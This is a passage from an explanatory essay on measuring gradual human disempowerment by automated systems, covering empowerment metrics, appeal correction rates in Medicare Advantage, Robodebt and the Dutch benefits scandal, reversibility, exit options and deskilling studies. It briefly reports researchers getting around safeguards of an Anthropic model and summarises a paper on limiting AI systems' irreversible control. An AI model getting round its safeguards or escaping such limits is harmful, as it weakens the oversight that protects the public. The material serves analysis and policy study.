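P₀ is this year's value, P₁ is next year's, and so on. E is the average over possible futures, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight of each year relative to the one before. A larger η increases the penalty for uneven power over time, and a larger ρ increases the penalty for uncertainty about that power. Suppose there is one person over two years, with ξ, η and ρ equal to 1 and hardly any discounting. Two years with 2 bits each give L = 1. A year with 0 bits followed by a year with 10 bits gives almost exactly 0, so having a lot of power later doesn't make up for a period without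 any.

The weight δ strongly affects how much a slow loss counts. If δ is 0.95 a year, powerlessness fifty years from now counts for about 8 per cent as much as powerlessness today, and if δ is 0.99, it counts for about 61 per cent. A government could make gradual disempowerment almost disappear from its forecasts by choosing the lower figure.

Helping one person can take power from another, and a measure of each user's power alone would miss this. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained simulated assistants to increase one user's empowerment in a grid of walls and movable boxes, with a bystander present. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the conditions. On the same layouts, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants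 were not always worse for the bystander. An office assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager would disempower the manager's colleagues in much the same way.

Individual scores also leave out people's ability to change things by acting together, which matters for a democracy. One tenant among ten million could never have changed the housing system alone, so her score for that goal was close to zero before the automation and still is. Many people acting together could have changed the system before, but the country has lost that ability. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest scoring groups on their collective goals as well. This seems essential for detecting gradual disempowerment, but it makes the calculation far larger.

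### Useless options and swapped buttons

Suppose the automated manager now lets the tenant choose her wall colour from eight shades. With two flats and eight colours, there are sixteen possible results.

| Choice on offer | Empowerment | POWER | Attainable goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight flats | 3 bits | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| Two renovated flats | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Two flats, eight colours, if colour matters as much as the flat | 4 bits | 0.94 | 4 bits |
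| Two flats, eight colours, if nobody cares about colour | 4 bits | 0.67 | 1 bit |

The empowerment measure incorrectly shows her having more control than she had under the old office. The other two measures avoid this error only if whoever lists the goals leaves out paint or gives it little weight.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this error can be arbitrarily large. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven switches that don't affect them. On each move she can flip one switch or none, which gives eight possible results, so her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Another robot freezes the switches but lets her attain any of the goals, and her empowerment is only 3.7 bits.

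They also examine goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. It is high when different wishes lead to different results, even if people don't get what they wish for. Suppose a panel has two buttons and delivers the intended result 90 per cent of the time, and somebody then swaps the wires. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of getting what she wants drops to zero. She could restore that chance by learning about the swap and pressing the other button, so here her power depends entirely on what she knows.

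### Why nobody can calculate this for a country

Yang and colleagues describe empowerment as computationally intractable in worlds with many dimensions, so researchers use approximations. A world described by only thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. Heitzig and Potham can calculate their 2025 measure exactly only in small games. They tested it in a simulated grid with one robot, one human and a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way, though it had no information about where the human wanted to go. This is encouraging evidence that the measure captures something real, though it comes from a very small test.

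The main obstacle is the model of the world, and faster computers wouldn't remove it. To score the invented country, an analyst would have to specify what officials, companies and AI systems would do if millions of people wanted the housing system changed, which is exactly what is in dispute. Whether the analyst calculated that citizens had plenty of power or little would depend on whether the model assumed that ministers could still change the system. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn of "wishful thinking" in convenient models of the world and of human behaviour.

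### Audits and surveys that could stand in

The formulas are still useful as a guide to what to look for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that needs only two statistics from a system's records. One is p, the share of attempts in which people got what they were trying to get. The other is the average number of goals on a list that each outcome satisfies, whether or not anyone intended it. Dividing this by the length of the list gives q, the success rate to expect by chance. Goal revelation is then at least

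p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

If tenants request each of eight flats equally often and every tenant gets one flat, a system that ignored requests would still grant about one in eight, so q is 1/8. A system that grants 80 per cent of requests scores at least 1.7 bits, and one that grants 12.5 per cent may be ignoring them. An auditor should also check that p, the share of requests granted, is above q, because a system that reliably denied people what they asked for would also score above zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against rewarding a system for its score.

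A serious weakness of this check is that it can miss the removal of options. Once the manager offers only two of the eight flats, tenants stop requesting the other six, and the share of successful requests may rise to 100 per cent. To find the loss, an auditor would have to keep the original list and send testers to ask for the flats no longer on offer.

An audit of this kind could cover many public services. The auditor would write down twenty goals, such as moving to another district or getting an official to explain a refusal, and assign them at random to testers with no special knowledge. The success rate for each goal estimates C directly, including for goals that hardly anyone now pursues. If testers achieve twelve of the goals 90 per cent of the time and never achieve the rest, the sum with ζ = 2 is 12 × 0.81 = 9.72, or 3.3 bits. If ten years later they achieve only five goals at the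 same rate, the result is 2.0 bits. The list should stay fixed over the years, and ordinary people should help to write it so that it doesn't fill up with trivial choices such as paint colours. Testers can't attempt collective goals, but an auditor could count how many election promises to change a system led to a change, which for the housing system is none out of three.

Surveys are cheaper, and development economists have used them to study empowerment for decades. Data2X (2019), an organisation that promotes better data on women and girls, cites the economist Naila Kabeer's definition of empowerment as an expansion in people's ability to make strategic life choices, particularly where others had denied them that ability. Data2X also relays a warning that people don't always experience empowerment as a rise in confidence and wellbeing.

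The Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative's survey module (OPHI, 2012) covers work, household duties, major purchases, health crises, and participation in groups and politics. Respondents rate their overall empowerment in their own lives and in their community on a ladder. Questions about motives separate what they do under coercion from what they do for other reasons.

These questions suit a woman whose husband or in-laws decide things for her. They would work less well in the invented country, where a couple may share every household decision but have no influence over the housing system. Most of the module would show no change, and only the questions on community and politics would have much chance of revealing the loss. All the questions also measure only perceived control.

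A better survey would ask people about specific goals from the auditor's list: "If you wanted to do this, could you, and how?" Someone who can't name a route has little power to reach the goal, even if a route exists. Testers could then try the routes people name. If 70 per cent of tenants say they could get an official to reconsider a decision, but only 20 per cent of testers who try their routes succeed, most of that confidence is misplaced.

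## Whether decisions can still be reversed

Getting an official to reconsider a decision is only the first step in reversing it. A useful measure records who may reverse the decision, how long that takes, what it costs, how often people succeed, and whether they get back what they had before. Suppose a tenant in the invented country appeals against an order to move and wins. Official statistics would count her appeal as successful even if it took fourteen months and a month's wages in fees, and another family was living in her flat by the time she won.

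Being able to reverse one decision also doesn't mean being able to withdraw the system that made it, so both abilities need measuring. The housing system could grant every justified appeal even if no government could change the rules it applies.

### Why appeal statistics mislead

Suppose an agency's software makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. People appeal against 1 per cent of them, and reviewers overturn 80 per cent of those, or 8,000 decisions. Neither the agency nor its critics can tell from the 80 per cent whether appeals work or whether the software is terrible without checking the 990,000 decisions that nobody appealed against.

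If an audit finds that 10 per cent of those were wrong, that adds 99,000 errors. Counting every overturned decision as wrong and every upheld one as right, there were 107,000 wrong decisions in all. The correction rate is the share of all wrong decisions that end up reversed:

correction rate = 8,000 / 107,000 ≈ 7.5%

If the audit had found only 1 per cent wrong, the correction rate would have been 45 per cent, with the same appeal statistics. The audit can be small, since a random sample of 1,000 unappealed decisions would narrow the estimated correction rate in the first case to between about 6 and 9 per cent.

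Without an audit, the appeal rate is a rough guide to the correction rate. If unappealed decisions are wrong as often as appealed ones, the two rates are equal, which here means a correction rate of 1 per cent. The correction rate is higher if people appeal mainly when they have a good case.

### Care denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage for a fixed payment per person. Insurers can therefore gain by refusing care. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need their insurer's approval in advance for some services, and some insurers use AI to review these requests.

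Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health research organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials.

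Audits of unappealed decisions are rare, but a real correction rate can be calculated from one that the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published in 2022, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Coding experts and doctors examined a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. They estimated that 1,631 of the week's 12,273 denials, or 13 per cent, were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed 343 of these within three months, so the correction rate was about 21 per cent.

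That figure is approximate, because the margin of error for reversals runs from 1.4 to 5.7 per cent of all denials. The rules were also too vague for the auditors to say whether the regulator would have found all of these denials improper. But in the sample, insurers reversed every appealed denial that met the rules. Most of the uncorrected errors remained because nobody appealed. Successful appeals could also be slow, and one insurer took five weeks to approve a scan for an 81-year-old woman with cancer.

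Overturn rates can be a poor guide even to which decisions are worst. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports the inspector general's newer figures on care after a hospital stay. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed on appeal |
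|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The success rates range from 36 to 95 per cent, but the share of denials reversed hardly varies. Only an audit could show which kind of facility has the most uncorrected errors.

A reversal also doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong, since the first request may have lacked a document. KFF adds that an insurer may prefer to give in, because an appeal it rejects goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would harm the insurer's public quality rating. Some reversals don't last. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) relays an account from the head of a nursing-home chain, who had helped residents appeal up to twelve times to continue their stays, "winning every time". Twelve such wins count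 as twelve successes in the statistics, so a good measure would also record how often people have to win the same case again.

The warning sign here was a low appeal rate combined with a high success rate. *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns*, published by the HHS Office of Inspector General in September 2018, identified it in insurers' data for 2014 to 2016. People had appealed against 1 per cent of denials of care and payment, and insurers had overturned 75 per cent of the denials appealed. The inspector general advised the regulator to watch for insurers with extreme rates, but did not record that advice as implemented until August 2024. The regulator checks samples of denials each year, but in 2022 it still did not calculate an overall rate of wrongful denials.

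### Robodebt: rulings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, averaged people's annual income from tax records over the year's fortnights and demanded repayment from welfare recipients whose benefits seemed too high for that average. This method is wrong for anyone with irregular work. A student who earned A$13,000 over the summer and nothing during term would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she was entitled to benefits.

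People could appeal the welfare agency's debt decisions to an independent tribunal. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reported that the tribunal set aside 960 decisions out of 2,699 appeals, or 36 per cent, between March 2016 and March 2017. That is less than half the rate in Medicare Advantage, and it covers all kinds of welfare debt.

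The better warning was the tribunal's reasoning. From 2016 it repeatedly questioned the legal basis of averaging income, according to a minister's answer in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. An unlawful method affects everyone whose debt depends on it, not just the person who appeals. The department cancelled the debts in question and went on using the method. It also chose not to appeal to the tribunal's higher tier, where the cases would have become public, according to the findings of a royal commission (a public inquiry) reported in The Canberra Times. The manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry that she hadn't read a key ruling from 2017. She explained that her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year (The New Daily, 2023).

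The royal commission concluded that the scheme's probable illegality was apparent by the start of 2017. The scheme ended in mid-2020, after a court had found it unlawful. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports that the agency began 220,439 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so four-fifths of them began after the government should have known that the scheme was probably illegal.

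Two indicators, neither of which requires an audit, would have shown this by early 2017: the number of rulings against the agency on the same ground, and how long the agency had kept its method after the first such ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now urges every Australian agency to learn from the reviews it loses. Legislation has been slower. In March 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated government decisions, and argued that AI made it more urgent (Chaney, 2026).

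### The Dutch benefits scandal: when the courts agree with the error

A low number of successful appeals can be as bad a sign as a high number. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded ruinous repayments from them, in cases going back to 2005. It could reclaim a whole year's childcare benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it also selected applications for checking with a risk-scoring system that used the applicant's nationality as one of its factors.

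Parents who went to court usually lost. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required full repayment. The low overturn rate would have suggested that the authority's decisions were sound. An audit that used the court's own standard would also have found few errors, so the correction rate would have looked good.

Comparing the size of each repayment with the mistake behind it would have provided a useful indicator. The authority could have calculated this from its own files years before the scandal broke. The national ombudsman, who judges whether officials behave properly as well as lawfully, criticised the authority's harshness in August 2017 after investigating its treatment of more than 200 families. That was over two years before the court changed course and more than three years before the government resigned over the affair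 in January 2021. Auditors therefore need a standard of error that doesn't come solely from the body that hears the appeals.

### Withdrawing a whole system

In June 2026 the American government forced the withdrawal of two AI models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access either model. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

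Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic objected to the directive, arguing that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

The government allowed Mythos back for selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. This restored access to the models but not the way they had worked, so Bove's (2026) description of it in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* as a return to the earlier situation is only partly right. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per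 cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to future models.

The episode shows that a government can stop a widely used AI system within hours, and that a company can get such an order lifted in under three weeks. But this was an easy test, because few organisations could have come to depend on models that were three days old, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Withdrawing the invented country's housing system after twenty years would be far harder. The power also belonged to a few officials, and users had no say in the models' withdrawal or return. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, so the public could not judge the reasons for it.

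### What it is worth to be able to go back

Economists can put a value on keeping a decision reversible. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices that can't be undone, such as building on wild land. They showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will make such choices too readily, because the averages leave out the benefit of learning more before deciding.

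Suppose a city is considering whether to close its housing office and rely on software. Closing the office would save 10 million this year, but the city could never rebuild it. Next year the city will learn whether the software suits its people. There is a 60 per cent chance that it does, with a further gain of 50 million, and a 40 per cent chance that it doesn't, with a loss of 60 million.

| Choice | Expected value |
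|---|---|
| Never close the office | 0 |
| Close it now | 10 + (0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 60) = 16 million |
| Wait a year, then close it only if the software suits | 0.6 × 50 = 30 million |

Closing the office now looks better than never closing it, but waiting is worth almost twice as much. The city may do better still if it can use the software now and pay 8 million to keep the office ready to take over again, for an expected value of 10 − 8 + 30 = 32 million.

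Waiting helps only if the city can find out in the meantime whether the software suits people. Otherwise, the city just loses a year's savings. A government that tracked only welfare might keep the old office open for years and never discover a reason to use it.

### Irreversibility as the thing to control

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that safety depends less on AI systems always being right than on keeping irreversible power out of their hands. They score the control that a person, institution or AI system has as

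control = rate × impact × reach × φ,

where rate is how often it makes decisions, impact is how much each one matters, and reach is how many places each one takes effect. The last term, φ, is the share of its decisions that can change things without anyone outside being able to reverse them in substance. A reviewer who approves without checking would not lower φ.

Shu and Wei propose that AI systems should have no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or power grids, and no ability to expand their own powers faster than outsiders have approved. They present a theorem that under these three limits, the most powerful human institution always has more control than any AI system.

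According to the proof, the limits put a ceiling on an AI system's control, but the proof does not show that this ceiling is lower than the human institution's score. Suppose software makes a million minor decisions a year, each with an impact of 1 and a reach of 1, and φ is 0.9. Its score is 900,000. A ministry that makes a hundred decisions with an impact of 1,000 each scores at most 100,000 at the same reach. The software could obey all three limits and still score far higher than the ministry, much as one would expect under gradual disempowerment.

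Shu and Wei are more persuasive on how small risks add up. If each automated action has a one in a million chance of causing an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, a million of them have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. They also describe how reversing a decision becomes more expensive as an organisation relies on a system, cuts staff, lets its procedures for exceptions lapse and redesigns other work around the system's output. A choice that was easy to reverse at first may therefore become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should. A government could detect this by estimating every year the time and money needed to restore the previous arrangement, including the cost of changing supplier. If the estimate for the housing system had grown from two months to six years, ministers would have had a warning before the first of them failed to change it.

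### Are some irreversible choices good?

Hardly anyone would want to undo the eradication of smallpox or the abolition of slavery, which are among the best decisions in history. People also need many ordinary decisions to be final. A tenant would never have a secure home if her neighbours could reopen the allocation of her flat every year. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a hospital spends another year testing a system that would have caught her illness.

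More reversal is not always better. An agency could reach a correction rate of 100 per cent by reversing every decision it made, including the right ones, so auditors should also publish the share of correct decisions it reverses. Irreversible choices can also be right under Arrow and Fisher's argument. If closing the housing office saved the city 30 million this year instead of 10 million, closing it at once would be worth 36 million and better than waiting.

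The effect of an irreversible choice on the people who come after it also matters. Abolition took one option away from slaveholders and gave millions of people the power to make their own choices. The invented country's governments automated the allotment of flats step by step, for sensible reasons, and left every later government unable to change it, though nobody had voted for that.

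## Whether people can leave or manage without the system

Someone who can't get a decision reversed may still be able to walk away from whoever made it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that an unhappy customer, party member or citizen can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people more willing to stay and complain when they could leave.

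Being able to leave gives people influence even if nobody leaves. Partners in business or marriage mostly speak up rather than leave, but Lowenstein (2025), in an essay on Hirschman, explains that the unspoken possibility of leaving gives their requests urgency. A landlord whose tenant could easily move out next month has a reason to mend her boiler this month. If he mends it and she stays, the records contain no exit, even though he mended it because she could leave.

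A low exit rate therefore can't show whether people are content or trapped. Suppose that in two cities, 1 per cent of tenants move out each year. In one, moving takes a weekend, and tenants stay because the flats are good. In the other, anyone who leaves goes to the back of a nine-year queue for another flat. To tell the cities apart, a researcher could offer 500 randomly chosen tenants in each city a comparable flat elsewhere and pay their moving costs. If about 1 per cent accept, most tenants were content. If 20 per cent accept, many had wanted to leave and couldn't. As with the wives who had no income of their own, the lack of an exit becomes apparent only when someone wants to leave.

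Threatening to leave works only if leaving would hurt the other side. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* reworks Hirschman's framework into a general model of power, in which each side's choice depends on what the other is likely to do. Suppose a tenant threatens to leave over a broken boiler that would cost 400 to mend, and an empty flat would cost the landlord 1,500 in lost rent. Mending the boiler pays if he thinks there is more than about a 27 per cent chance that she will otherwise leave. If he could refill the flat within days and lose only 300, mending it would not pay even if she were certain to go. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar for workers, who may remain free to resign from firms that no longer need them. A measure of exit should therefore record how much a departure would hurt the institution as well as the person.

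Easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway kept performing poorly despite competition from lorries, because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries. It can also be unclear why people left. In Lowenstein's example, a diner stops going to a restaurant, and the owner has to guess whether the hamburger was to blame. If only the rich and well connected could opt out of the invented country's housing system, leaving might look easy on average while the system lost its most effective critics.

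### Measuring the way out

Switching cost is the money, time and lost benefits involved in moving to an alternative. Testers can measure it by switching, and an auditor should report the slowest tenth of attempts as well as the average. Companies can estimate their own switching costs more cheaply, but untested estimates may be badly wrong.

Counting alternatives is harder, because services with different names may depend on the same supplier. A common way to count them is

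effective number = 1 / Σ s²,

where s is each supplier's share of the market. Ten tutoring services of equal size would count as ten. If eight of them run on the same AI model and the other two on models of their own, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective number is only 1.5. The shares should refer to how many people each supplier could serve, since a small rival with no spare capacity is no exit for most people.

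Human or offline routes need a practical test too. Testers would try to renew a lease or get a prescription without using the automated service, and record how many succeeded and how long it took. A clerk who reads out the automated service's answer doesn't count as a separate route.

The remaining indicator is how well people perform without the system. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what people produce with AI from K, what they can do without it. The change in unassisted ability is

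ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is the level before a period of use and K₁ the level afterwards, including on new problems and after a delay. Companies' usage records can show output rising but reveal nothing about K. Someone has to remove the tool and test people.

### What happens to experts without the AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and their doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after,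 according to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

This may not have been a loss of skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have missed more. He also doubted that people with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and detection of advanced adenomas did not fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats such evidence as a reason for further research rather than a demonstrated effect.

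*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that removed the software altogether. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

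| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations. If so, the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But their trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent is within the margin of error, and that would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase.

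### Skills that people never build

Learners face a different problem, because they may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. The trial ran in about fifty classes at a Turkish school, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, another with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes.

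The ordinary chat raised practice grades by 48 per cent and the hint version raised them by 127 per cent. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chat scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group. The hint version largely avoided this harm, but its users did not score detectably higher than the textbook group, despite their much higher practice grades.

Adults at work can have the same trouble. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 experienced programmers completed two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group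 did not finish significantly faster, partly because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations, or otherwise worked to understand its code, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent, depending on their approach. Those who relied on it to write or repair the code averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. The programmers chose their own approach, so more motivated or capable people may have asked better questions.

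The size of the harm can depend on details of the experiment. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with an AI that already had the answers, then removed it without warning. The AI group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had AI. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid being excluded by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, which selected participants with a test before anyone had AI, the gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the other group 77 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but in the second the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

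Other studies find no harm, or even a benefit. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that participants kept some of the gains from AI when they answered questions without it, though these questions came straight after the task and concerned the same problem. Fan describes a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, but people who had used the assistant to generate text lost theirs. However, in Barcaui's trial of 120 people, those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

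Together, the trials give good evidence that AI can damage learning when it supplies answers, and that a different design can prevent much of the damage. They don't establish that whole populations are losing skills. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Fan, 2026) comes closer to that scale, examining millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It reports that students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and that their scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. Any school that gives both kinds of test could track the gap between the scores.

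### When a lost skill is a loss of control

Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. They don't count it as disempowering, for example, when people can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation.

A measure of control should also account for whether people could notice that the system was wrong and manage without it until they had replaced it. Losing the ability to navigate without satellites may do a driver almost no harm, because she can read road signs and will usually notice if the system has sent her to the wrong town. The same loss can do a navy considerable harm, because a warship's crew might have to navigate while an enemy jams the signals. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching its students to navigate by the stars.

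By this test, the programmers' weakness at finding errors is more worrying than forgetting how to type a command would be, because they need to find errors to judge the assistant's code. A hospital whose doctors had come to rely on one detection program would lose less control if it could quickly borrow another that worked independently. A country doesn't need everyone to keep every skill, but it does need enough people who can do the work in the right places, and a national average won't show whether it has them.

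### Leaving alone and leaving together

Firms in an industry may be free to stop using an AI system but unable to afford to stop first. For example, ten haulage companies might use the same AI dispatcher and each make a profit of 5 million a year. If they all stopped using it, each would make 4 million, but a company that stopped alone would lose customers to the others and make only 1 million. The supplier then raises its annual fee by 3 million, leaving each company with 2 million. All ten would now make more if they stopped together, but a company that stopped alone would still make only 1 million. An investigator who asked them one at a time would therefore hear that the dispatcher was worth paying for.

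The opposite can happen too, where any one person can leave the system but not everyone can at once. If a city's human housing clerks can handle 600 tenants a month, a dozen testers will reach them easily, but the clerks could not keep up if the software failed and 100,000 tenants needed them. An audit should therefore count how many people a fallback could serve at once, as well as check whether it works for one.

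Both problems bear on an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Republican chairmen of two US House committees published it in November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. The chairmen warn that if the models become entrenched in the same way, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

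The evidence from companies is less alarming than this warning. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one that it had built into a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others. Software is also usually easier to replace than equipment on radio masts. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running its copy even if the developer withdraws the model, though the company might lose access to later versions.

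Competition is a harder obstacle. The committee found that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance that companies wanted, so a firm that gave up Chinese models on its own would pay more than its rivals or get worse results. A rule requiring all American firms to give them up would remove that disadvantage among them, but not against foreign competitors. The 25 families also provide fewer than 25 independent alternatives, since one change in Chinese policy or American law could affect them all.

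Spending figures would not have shown most of this dependence. Airbnb uses customised Chinese models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the developers anything. A government that wanted to track such dependence would have to ask companies which models they run and how long each would take to replace.

### How a withdrawal drill would work

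A withdrawal drill would test those answers by having an organisation work without its AI for a while. The invented country could run one in its housing offices, with officials allotting flats by hand. Ideally, it would have tested the officials before installing the system, to establish K₀. If it hadn't, it could estimate K₀ from old case files, or repeat the drill every year and track how the results change.

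The sample has to be large enough to reveal a serious decline. Suppose 10 per cent of allotments are wrong with the system running, and the government wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 15 per cent without it. Reviewers would have to check about 690 decisions made with the system and 690 made without it. Decisions from the same office tend to resemble one another, which might double the number needed. The government could therefore pick 56 offices at random, switch off the system in half of them, and have outside reviewers check 50 decisions from each office without knowing which offices had worked by hand.

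Two weeks would be a reasonable minimum for the drill. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people had only three problems on which to adjust to losing the AI, so the results may partly reflect surprise or annoyance. If officials struggle on the first day but recover by the tenth, their skills were probably rusty rather than lost. Managers should know roughly when the drill will happen so that they can protect urgent cases, but not the exact date, or staff will rehearse for it.

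Withdrawing the system can also do harm. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 39.5 per cent with it. At those rates, withdrawing the software from 1,250 examinations would leave polyps undetected in about 95 more patients. A hospital could reduce the risk by running the software on a screen visible only to a second doctor, who would point out any missed polyps before the examination ended. Drills should exclude emergencies, and organisers should decide beforehand what level of errors or delay would end a drill early.

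If officials do worse without the AI, that may only show that it is useful. It is more worrying if their unassisted results are worse than before the system arrived, or decline from one yearly drill to the next while the service's ordinary results hold steady. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, urge organisations to adopt working practices that preserve staff's skills, and regular periods without the system could be one of them.

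A drill in 28 offices can't show directly what would happen if the system failed everywhere, but it supplies the numbers for an estimate. If each office receives 100 cases a day and can handle 60 by hand, its backlog grows by 40 a day. If it can tolerate a backlog of 1,000 cases before families start losing their homes, it can last

1,000 / (100 − 60) = 25 working days.

If replacing the system would take six months, the country can't safely leave it, even if every official in the drill allotted flats perfectly.

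## Whether human overseers still catch errors

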